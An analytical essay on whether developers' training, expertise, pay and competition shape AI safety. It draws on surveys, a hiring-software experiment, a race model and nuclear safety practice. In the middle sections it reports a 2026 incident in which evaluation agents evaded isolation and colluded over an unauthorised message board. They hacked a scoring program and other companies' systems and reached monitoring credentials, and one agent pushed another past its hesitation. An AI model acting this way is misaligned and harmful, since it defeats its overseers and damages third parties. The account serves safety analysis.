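| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Some students had concerns despite the low rank. The survey asked how they would feel about their work being used for military purposes, or by companies that exploited workers, harmed the environment, invaded people's privacy or damaged their mental health. If a student's concerns conflicted with the record of a company they had applied to, for example on privacy, the survey gave examples of what the company had done and asked about the apparent conflict. Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% of these students already had some awareness of the examples. Only 55% of those with a conflict said they were now less likely to apply.

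The others explained why not. About a fifth said the salary and prestige outweighed their concerns. A similar share argued that any large company would do something objectionable, or offered another moral defence. Others said that it depended on which team they joined, that responsibility lay with managers and lawmakers, or that the company would just hire somebody else. Several worried about finding any job, and one would accept an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless.

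Some of these reasons are better than others. A student who can't pay the rent has a strong reason to take a job she is offered, and a person who will work on a map application isn't obviously responsible for her employer's military contracts. But an engineer at a frontier developer could use the same reasons to justify working on a model she considered unsafe. She could tell herself that someone else would do it, that her part was small, and that the decision belonged to the executives. A company could likewise argue that a rival will build the system if it doesn't.

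The students also misjudged one another. Among final-year students and recent graduates, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violated people's privacy, but only 1% thought their field felt that way. This may affect behaviour more than any gap in their education, because people who believe they are alone in objecting have less reason to speak up. An hour spent showing students the results of such a survey might do more than another hour on privacy theory, though nobody seems to have tried it.

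The survey can't show whether ethics teaching affected anyone's choices, because it had no comparison group of students without such teaching, who might have cared even less. Its respondents were volunteers, mostly from a few universities, and the researchers chose which issues counted as ethical. Some students saw no conflict because they disagreed with the researchers. One said it would be an honour to serve the country through their work. The questions did not cover the dangers of advanced AI. Applying for a job is also several steps away from building an unsafe product, and some conscientious people join a company because they want to improve it.

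### The finished software

The best experiment on this subject measured the software itself. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked about 400 machine learning engineers to write software that would predict people's scores on a maths test from the sort of information found on a job application. Each engineer's software then made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew.

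About 80% of the engineers were students in a machine learning bootcamp at a large research university, where the task counted as graded homework. The rest were freelancers with a median of about three years' experience. Most of the students were early in their careers, but 31% had already worked as software engineers at a household-name company.

The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. Three received unrepresentative training data with a realistic bias against women, and the fourth received representative data. Employers have similarly unrepresentative data when they train hiring software on their existing staff, because they never find out how well the people they rejected would have done.

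| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biased | None | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative | None | Less biased predictions, and engineers worked longer |
| Biased | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mostly not because of reduced bias |
| Biased | The same reminder and a plain-language paper on correcting such data | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but worse software overall than with the reminder alone |

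Biased training data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers putting more hours into the task when they received representative data. The researchers also varied incentives at random within each group. According to the registration of *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019), students faced either a higher or a lower pass mark and could earn either more or less extra credit for accuracy. These incentives had a stronger effect on the engineers with better data, presumably because an extra hour's work achieved more.

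The reminder is the closest thing in the experiment to ethics training. It improved the software mostly by reducing random error, the kind that makes a bathroom scale show a different weight every time. Perhaps it made the engineers more careful in general. It did little about systematic error, the kind that makes a scale always add three kilos, even though this was the error it had warned them about. The engineers knew that their data might be biased but still had to work out how to correct it.

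The paper explained how to reduce bias, and the engineers who understood it did so, but most of the engineers who were given it didn't follow its advice. This suggests that circulating a short text won't always give people the safety expertise they need. The engineers who understood the paper may have been better programmers from the start, so the experiment doesn't prove that teaching the others to understand it would work equally well.

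Cowgill and colleagues also tested whether the engineers' backgrounds mattered. They ran the engineers' software on pairs of imaginary candidates who were identical except for gender and compared the predictions. They found no evidence that the software was less biased when the engineer was a woman, belonged to a minority, or showed less unconscious bias about gender and careers on a psychological test. The result is more informative about women, who made up 29% of the engineers, than about Black and Latino engineers, who together made up only about 5%.

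Background did affect which mistakes the engineers made. Two men's programs were more likely to be wrong about the same people than a man's and a woman's were. Averaging the predictions from men's and women's programs partly cancelled out the errors and improved accuracy. This is a good argument for mixed teams, whether or not women are more ethical programmers. Two people with the same training who test AI models for dangers may also overlook the same flaw, but the experiment did not examine that.

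Frontier developers should be careful about drawing either reassurance or alarm from these findings. Cowgill and colleagues caution that their results may be specific to their setting. Each engineer worked alone on a small program, and the researchers studied only one kind of harm. The engineers also had a personal incentive to remove bias, because the researchers scored their predictions against a representative population and biased software scored lower. In a company, a safer product may earn less money or launch later than a riskier one. If most of these engineers ignored advice that would have improved their scores, we shouldn't expect them to follow advice more readily when it conflicts with their financial interests.

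Data quality had the strongest influence in the experiment, and engineers often can't control it. A programmer might notice that the company's data is poor, but a manager usually decides whether to pay for better data.

### Do models take after their makers?

The evidence on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, seems at first to show that their makers' outlook matters a great deal. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models from companies around the world. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures in as many of the six official UN languages as it supported. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked how positively the writer seemed to view the person.

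This method cleverly avoided asking models directly for their political opinions, which produces inconsistent answers. But each model rated its own descriptions, so two models could have written equally warm ones and rated them differently.

The differences between models were mostly unsurprising. American models answering in English gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese gave higher ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. American models also differed from each other. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with equality and environmental protection, and xAI's Grok to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

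The word "creators" in the title could refer to the engineers, but Buyl and colleagues did not measure any engineer's views. The views in a model's answers could also come from its training data or from company policy. Most developers disclose too little about how they design their models, so the researchers did not try to identify the causes, though some of their comparisons offer clues.

Training data probably explains much of the difference between languages. The same model, built by the same people, gave different assessments when questioned in Russian and in English. People writing in Russian and English tend to say different things about the same politicians, and the model learned from both. But models from different regions also differed in ways that made Buyl and colleagues think design choices matter too. Those choices include which texts a company puts into the training data, so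 the effects of data and design choices are hard to separate completely.

Policy seems to explain some of the other differences. The developers of a German model called Teuken set out to reflect European values, and its answers in French and Spanish stood out from those of every other model. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's was more favourable towards the United States and Europe than Baidu's. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds mainly for Chinese customers while Alibaba wants to compete abroad. This explanation could hold even if the engineers at both companies have the same political views.

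The groupings within the United States also fit poorly with the idea that models simply inherit their makers' politics. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's. Few people would have guessed this from the company leaders' reputations in 2024. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) covered the study's publication in a scientific journal in early 2026. All the models were more than a year old by then, and the companies may have changed their policies since.

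To isolate the effect of staff, researchers would have to give different people the same data and instructions, as Cowgill and colleagues did. Their experiment suggests that staff background matters much less than data. However, their engineers were doing a homework assignment with a right answer, which was a person's actual score on a maths test. There is no right answer to how warmly a chatbot should describe Edward Snowden, so the people who write its instructions and rate its answers have more room to follow their own opinions, and their background could matter more.

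Even so, a model's political outlook is different from its safety record, since a progressive chatbot and a conservative one could be equally willing to help someone make a weapon. If staff do pass their values on to models, the values most relevant to safety are probably more mundane, such as how much evidence staff want before believing a good test result.

### The experiment nobody has done

No study has measured whether training developers in ethics or safety makes the frontier models they build safer. Only a handful of companies build such models, and a large team builds each one, so researchers can't give the training to one group of companies and withhold it from another. Comparing existing companies wouldn't help much, because a developer that trains its staff well may also have more money or more cautious executives. Researchers would also need a reliable measure of each model's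 safety, which is difficult to get if models can detect when they are being tested.

A company could still run a useful experiment on a smaller scale. It could train a randomly chosen half of its evaluation staff, then later give everyone a set of test results with some serious flaws hidden in it. It could count how many flaws each group found and how many they reported. It could then tell both groups that the launch was days away and compare how many people in each still objected.

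## Do AI labs have the safety expertise they need?

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, thinks the company has badly neglected hiring people who learned to prevent disasters in other fields. He spent three and a half years there, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express. In an October 2026 essay for *The Atlantic* explaining his resignation, he writes that he met no colleague at OpenAI with professional experience in aviation safety or nuclear operations.

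That is one man's recollection of a large company, and he may have missed somebody. But he wrote up the safety evidence for 12 launches, so he would probably have met a veteran of those industries if such people had much influence over launches.

Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes Robinson calling his former colleagues smart and hard-working and saying they "try to make good choices". But he thinks success has taught them the wrong lesson. Because they built a hugely successful company by moving fast and fixing things afterwards, they expect to be able to fix the next thing too. Mint quotes him describing this attitude as "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

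He wants AI companies to rely more on the safety expertise of other fields. He also wants researchers to develop new science, before anyone builds much more capable models, to ensure that such models make safe choices when nobody is watching. An airline safety manager could start teaching a lab how to handle warnings right away, but hiring one wouldn't supply the new science.

OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". This policy statement doesn't address whether the staff have the experience to carry it out. The company has also failed to meet this standard at least once. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that a break-in by its own models that July "should never have occurred".

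### What safety-critical industries do

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and similar industries begin with hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. They can trace the effects of a small failure, such as a stuck valve, or work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Then they decide whether to remove each hazard or guard against it.

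They also assume that any single safeguard will sometimes fail, so they build several layers. In a typical nuclear plant, metal tubes enclose the fuel, a steel vessel encloses the tubes, and a concrete building encloses the vessel. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that Robinson wants AI labs to work more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", where one person's error can't cause a catastrophe.

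Incident reporting lets an industry learn from mistakes that did little or no damage. American pilots can confidentially report their own errors to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and reporting an accidental violation usually protects them from a penalty. This gives a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway a reason to report it. If many pilots report the same mistake, the airport can change the lights before there is an accident.

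Some industries also require operators to write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Critics can then challenge specific steps in the argument. But its quality depends on the people who write it. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

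Finally, these industries try to make safety officers independent of production, so that the person who can stop the work doesn't report to the manager responsible for meeting the deadline.

### When two checks fail together

Multiple safeguards protect people much less when the same thing can disable all of them. Suppose a hypothetical lab runs two checks on a model, and each misses 5% of dangerous faults. If the checks are independent, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other more likely, both will miss only 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of those faults.

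Now suppose both checks rely on the same logging software, which fails 2% of the time and blinds them both. They miss every fault that occurs during those failures, and 0.25% of the faults that occur in the remaining 98% of the time:

0.02 + (0.98 × 0.0025) = 0.02245

About 2.2% of faults now get through, nine times as many as before. Adding a third check that uses the same logs and also misses 5% would only reduce this to about 2.0%, while making the logging software fail half as often would reduce it to about 1.2%. A lab that didn't know about the shared weakness would probably add the third check.

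Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause disables several safeguards at once. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the nuclear plant off from the electricity grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. The plant could have coped with losing one generator, but having several gave little protection because one wave could reach nearly all of them.

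AI evaluations can also have common causes of failure. A model that can detect when it is being tested might pass ten different tests only because it recognizes them as tests. The testers can be another common cause, since people with similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes, as Cowgill and colleagues' hiring-software experiment suggested. A lab whose testers all trained in machine learning therefore has a reason to hire someone from an airline, even if she is no better at testing than they are.

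### How much of this carries over to AI?

Nuclear engineers understand the physics of how reactors fail, and they can use the records of many similar pumps to estimate how often one will break. AI developers train a model instead of designing its behaviour piece by piece, and they can't yet interpret most of what it has learned. They therefore can't list everything it might do wrong, and any figure like the 5% in the illustration would be partly a guess. They also replace models too quickly to gather years of operating records for any one of them.

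This contrast is easy to exaggerate. The operators at Chernobyl in 1986 didn't know that the emergency shutdown could briefly increase the reactor's power in the state they had brought it to. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* pointed out that people in aviation and nuclear power learned much of what they know from disasters.

A bigger difference is that an AI system, unlike a stuck valve, may try to get around a safeguard that is preventing it from completing a task. What it learns in getting past one layer may also help it with the next. This makes the problem more like computer security or guarding a prison than maintaining a power station. It also makes failure rates harder to estimate, because a safeguard that has worked a thousand times may stop working altogether once a model finds its weakness.

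The safety practices most likely to carry over to AI are those that govern what people do, such as rules about who must be told of a warning or who can stop a test. These rules work whether or not anyone understands the system. They may matter more when nobody does, because staff who can't predict a system's behavior depend heavily on noticing what it has just done.

### The Hugging Face incident

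An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is a good test of how much these practices could have helped. The company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. Some agents got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find ways to cheat on the evaluation. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

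OpenAI published its findings on 26 August. On the same day, two outside groups, METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), summarising that investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an improvised, unapproved message board. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting it.

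According to OpenAI, many agents had read about the test online and believed that the scoring program would check how they had found their answers. The version OpenAI used did not. Many of the agents kept attacking another company for days after they had an answer the scoring program would have accepted.

The timeline below combines OpenAI's account with two news reports, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

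| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note asking other agents for a file it could not find |
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
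| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its evaluations, and agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to the agents, and it connected them to the attack |

### Would ordinary safety engineering have caught it?

Ordinary safety engineering would probably have stopped the incident several weeks earlier. By late May somebody at OpenAI had seen both behaviours that later made the attack possible. But the leaders who handled the security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board or realise how much the agents were communicating. They repaired the service, which happened to wipe the board, and the tests started again. Incident reporting exists to get this kind of information to the people who need it.

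A safety case could also have helped. To justify running the evaluation, it would have had to include the claim that the agents couldn't reach the internet or one another. The team that saw otherwise in late May would then have had proof that the argument was wrong. Under a strict rule, the run would have stopped until someone could write a better one. Without a written claim to check an observation against, a team may regard it as merely odd.

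The alert of 27 June is more troubling, because the warning did reach people who could act on it. Axios reports that it concerned agents using the message board to move through the network, and that the on-call staff judged that the evaluation didn't need to stop. They may not have understood what they were seeing, or they may have been reluctant to interrupt a test that colleagues wanted. OpenAI has since required staff to pause activity that triggers the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They no longer have to prove that something is dangerous before stopping it, an approach that would be familiar to a nuclear operator.

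OpenAI also ran these evaluations without its best safeguards. It left out the layers of controls that protect its public products, and the software that monitors many of its training runs by reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that running the model with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

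Both findings make the safeguards look somewhat better than they are. OpenAI made them after the event, when it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when more than a thousand agents are sharing what they learn, since one that finds a way out can tell the others. Still, the findings suggest that OpenAI already had tools that would have helped but hadn't switched them on.

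OpenAI did this because testers have to remove some of a model's restraints to find out the most it can do. Jet engine makers similarly break a fan blade off a running engine on purpose to see whether the casing holds, but they do it on a test stand and keep the walls around it in place. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded during a safety test for which the operators had switched off some of its protective systems. Someone who had spent a career in nuclear power might well have asked why OpenAI was testing its most dangerous models under weaker protection than it gave its public ones.

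Hazard analysis might have found another weakness in the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have been impossible. During the attack, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the main model to be "highly persistent" (a phrase CyberScoop quotes from OpenAI's technical report), and training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. An analyst who asked what a very persistent agent would do with an impossible task might not have predicted an attack on Hugging Face, but would have had good reason to give the agent a safe way to give up.

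Ordinary methods are much less likely to have predicted how the agents influenced one another. They divided up the work, and some abandoned their own tasks to gather things that might help the group. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Other agents looked at the message board, judged that the activity there was wrong and refused to join in. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that taught models to work together on shared tasks. A reactor engineer's checklist would not cover this, because the parts of a reactor cannot persuade one another to act.

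A monitor can catch behaviour that nobody predicted. For example, it can detect unauthorised internet access whatever the agent's reason for seeking it. The agents also used previously unknown software flaws, but a good second layer of security should catch an intruder who gets through the first. Engineers call this layering "defense in depth", and OpenAI's technical report includes it in the plans for the company's research systems.

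A capable agent may also attack the monitoring meant to detect it. The agents that got into OpenAI's internal systems could read 956 stored secrets, and Axios reports that these included credentials for part of the company's security monitoring. An agent that can tamper with the monitoring could make every safeguard that relies on it fail together. Better organisation would have given OpenAI weeks of extra time in 2026, but it wouldn't have stopped the model from looking for a way out, and the extra time might help less against a more capable model.

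Most of what outsiders know about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the story was told. The outside investigation could do little to check OpenAI's account. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes three people working at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings came before that period, in late May and on 27 June, so the investigators were much better able to study the agents' behavior than the company's.

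In the United States, plane crashes are investigated by a federal agency separate from the airlines and their regulator, and an investigation often takes a year or more. METR wants independent investigators to examine serious AI incidents too. They would look for root causes, including whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A lab that releases a new model every few months may not want to wait for the result.

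### Can developers keep learning from failures?

Robinson mainly criticizes iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of fixing problems as they appear in use. He says it "guarantees periodic failures". That is true almost by definition, because the practice relies on learning from failures. Whether this is a good objection depends on what the alternative is and how bad the failures are.

The less anyone knows about how models fail, the stronger the case for iterative deployment. A company that kept every model private for five years would avoid many small public failures, but it might then release a far more powerful system to people who had never used anything like it, and the surprises would all come at once. Airlines also put new aircraft into service before they know every fault, then correct those they find.

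But Robinson argues that the stakes of inevitable failures grow with the technology's capabilities, so each lesson comes with more harm than the last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each generation of models fails half as often as the previous one but each failure does three times as much damage. The expected damage then grows by half with every generation. After four generations it is about five times as high, even though the company can truthfully say that failures are sixteen times rarer.

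The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for each side. Small failures came first, as defenders of iterative deployment would expect, and OpenAI had about six weeks' notice of what the agents could do. The company has since made substantial changes, but it made most of them after the large failure rather than the small ones. Robinson also points to a later case in which a model got around restrictions on its internet access, so the lessons of July evidently didn't prevent every similar failure.

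The incident also happened before deployment, when no member of the public was using the research model, so OpenAI can't justify the damage as necessary for learning how people use its products. Hugging Face also hadn't agreed to take part in the experiment. The argument for iterative deployment supports releasing modest systems carefully, but it doesn't justify a company running its strongest models internally without the monitors it already has.

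In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last one we get. This is a personal opinion and hard to test. But iterative deployment depends on further warnings. Each dangerous ability has to appear in a form small enough to survive, and the developer has to notice it in time. The events of May and June are mildly encouraging about the first condition but rather discouraging about the second.

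### How many people work on safety?

A lab may also have too few safety staff, whatever their background. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported the best-known estimate for a frontier developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that about 30 people there had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of work, and that only about 16 remained. His estimate covers one kind of safety work at one company. It doesn't show how many people OpenAI employs in that work now, or how OpenAI compares with Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI.

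Any newer figure would depend on who counts as safety staff. A narrow count might include only researchers who study how to keep advanced AI under control. A broader one could add people who run evaluations, write system cards, secure the computers or stop chatbots from giving out dangerous instructions. Robinson would be in the broad count but might not be in the narrow one. A company can therefore announce a much larger number than its critics do without either side lying.

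Staff also move between jobs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI redirected employees to security, safety and alignment. A count the following week would have shown a larger safety workforce, although nobody in it had become more experienced. Totals for the whole field have the same problem, and whoever compiles them must also decide how to count university researchers, part-time staff and outside groups such as METR. A fair comparison would count full-time equivalents doing the same specified work on the same date.

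Even then, the number wouldn't show what these people had done before. Obsolete reports that after a change of leadership in OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, a 2020 Harvard graduate began managing its daily operations under a more senior head. Nobody has decades of experience testing frontier models, so youth doesn't prove incompetence. But someone who graduated in 2020 hasn't had time for a long earlier career in a safety-critical workplace such as a nuclear plant, so a team led this way has to get that experience from someone else.

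A headcount also doesn't measure how safety staff will respond to a warning. OpenAI had people on call on 27 June, but twice as many people with the same training and instructions might still have let the evaluation run.

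## Do competition and pay override what developers know?

A developer who knows a system is dangerous may still build it if she expects a rival to build a more dangerous one, or if she would lose her job by refusing. Competition puts pressure mostly on companies, and pay mostly on their employees.

### A race in which everyone knows the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of competition between AI developers. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

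Suppose one team has a capability of 0.9 and its rival has 0.7. If the weaker team takes no precautions, it scores 0.7. The stronger team can then win only if 0.9 − *s* is more than 0.7, so *s* must be below 0.2. Even if the stronger team wins, the chance of disaster is therefore over 80%.

The weaker team may not want to go that far, because a disaster would hurt it too. Its choice depends on how much it minds losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, *e*. A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, so losing is as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1, and the team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0.

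If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader settles on a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 1, the safety level is 0.2 and the risk is 80%. If *e* is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. The weaker team then gains nothing by overtaking. It would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, for an expected payoff of 0.2, and it can expect the same by staying behind, since the leader has a 40% chance of success and that success is worth 0.5 to the weaker team.

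Every team in this race knows exactly how risky its AI is and accepts the risk to win. More safety training would therefore change nothing, and an ethics course would help only if it made the teams care less about losing.

Some kinds of knowledge make the race more dangerous. The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to teams with an *e* of 1, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

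| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that an uninformed team lacks. AI companies compare their released models on public leaderboards, so their situation is probably closer to that of the informed team.

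### What the race model leaves out

These percentages depend on numbers chosen for the example and on some false assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. Only first place counts in the race model, but several AI companies sell similar products at the same time, and the runner-up can make a great deal of money. The model also leaves out courts, regulators and customers. A real company may have to pay damages if its product injures someone, and it may lose business if the injury makes the news. Some customers will pay extra for safety, such as a bank that needs an AI agent that won't delete its accounts.

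Readers raised similar objections in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One suggested that developers will have to make an AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world, and proposed adding a government regulator to the race model.

These outside pressures work best on harms that are easy to trace and small enough for a company to cover. A court can make a company pay for a wrong diagnosis, but if a catastrophe cost more than the company owned, investors would bear only part of the loss. In the worst case, nobody would be left to sue. Liability and reputation could therefore make ordinary AI products much safer while doing little to prevent the disasters that worry Armstrong and colleagues.

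The race model is too optimistic in other ways. Any team in it can be completely safe by going slowly enough, but Bengio thinks nobody yet knows how to make a superhuman AI safe at any speed. Teams in the model also judge their own risks perfectly. If real teams misjudge their risks, the one that most underestimates the danger will take the fewest precautions and get ahead, so the winner is likely to be overconfident.

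### Why one refusal changes little

Individual developers face a similar problem inside their companies. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in AI development*, imagine developers who find that their hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Fixing the bias may make the tool perform less well. The developers tell their managers, who may ignore them or threaten to replace them. Strümke and colleagues based the example on conversations with developers who approached them at conferences, often to ask whether they should risk their jobs over such a problem.

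They call this a social dilemma. Society would do best if everyone behaved in a certain way, but people don't because each would lose too much by doing it. Imagine a team of ten engineers that needs eight to finish a product on time. If one refuses to work on it, she loses her job and the product still comes out on schedule. If three refuse, the product is delayed. All ten might privately want a delay, but none wants to refuse first without knowing whether two more will follow.

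A company can face the same dilemma, since it may lose customers to less scrupulous rivals if it alone bears the cost of ethical development. Strümke and colleagues think the solution has to start with developers, because a company can't build an unethical product if nobody is willing to work on it. That is true, but almost every qualified person would have to refuse, because the company needs only enough people who don't mind or who need the money.

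The dilemma is weaker for people who are hard to replace. A company could quickly find another programmer to finish a hiring tool, but suddenly losing several people who know how to run its largest training projects might delay a new model by months. If they act together, such people have more influence than most engineers.

### What engineers feel able to do

In *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it*, David Gray Widder (2022), then a doctoral student in software engineering, was optimistic that individual programmers could refuse work on ethical grounds. He told them that their skills were in such high demand that they could change jobs, or "vote with our feet", with little or no loss of pay. He ended by asking readers to take a survey about their ethical concerns.

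Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *It's about power*. They surveyed 115 people, who had a median of 15 years' coding experience, and interviewed 21 of them. Military uses were the most common concern, followed by privacy, advertising and surveillance. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns. Money worries, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and their organisations' incentives limited what they could do.

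Engineers' chances of getting a concern addressed depended on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer found an error in safety software for construction cranes. There had been several high-profile crane accidents, so the company welcomed the warning and investigated. Another suggested making a virtual-reality product usable by people with one hand and was told that "nobody asked for it". A third worked for a payday lender and objected to payday lending itself. He never found a useful way to raise this, because he expected the founders to answer, "Alright, leave, I guess."

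An engineer at a frontier developer who finds a flaw in a safety filter is in much the same position as the engineer with the crane. If she thinks the company shouldn't train its next model at all, she is closer to the man at the payday lender. The greatest dangers may therefore be the hardest to raise.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their study can't show how common such experiences are. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Even so, 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. Some of them may think such a tool is justified, and so would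 not be acting against their consciences.

Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that some developers stay quiet because they fear unemployment and others because they are highly paid. When you earn seven figures, he said, you're "gonna turn your head to a lot of things". This is one employer's opinion, and high pay can also have the opposite effect, because an engineer with a million dollars in the bank can afford to resign on principle. Pay she hasn't received yet, such as shares she would lose by leaving early, is most likely to keep her quiet.

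### What speaking up has cost

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and that its paperwork allowed it to cancel their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned) if they refused. Sam Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company then released former employees from the promise.

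OpenAI's threat may have kept departing employees quiet even though the company never carried it out, since it had no reason to punish people who stayed quiet. The threat also makes their statements from that period harder to interpret, because they could praise the company freely but risked punishment if they criticised it.

A more recent dispute concerns three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR, the outside group OpenAI had brought in. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager on the safety team.

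The fullest account is a *Wall Street Journal* article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper on the value of reading a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes down as it works) to catch misbehaviour. By summer 2026 they feared that companies would adopt designs in which people could read less of a model's reasoning. Balesni drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to do this. He says that after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal, he shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.

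On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI suspected a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had exchanged disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later the company dismissed all three. They deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the news site.

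OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In the full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company's research leaders did not say what the breach was, but said it went beyond what the researchers had described. They also said that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI never dismisses people for doing so.

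The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. Korbak says that his job included communicating with METR and that his managers objected to how he did it. Balesni says managers told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had access for recruiting and had asked the company to remove it. She admits opening a sensitive email by mistake but says she reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem.

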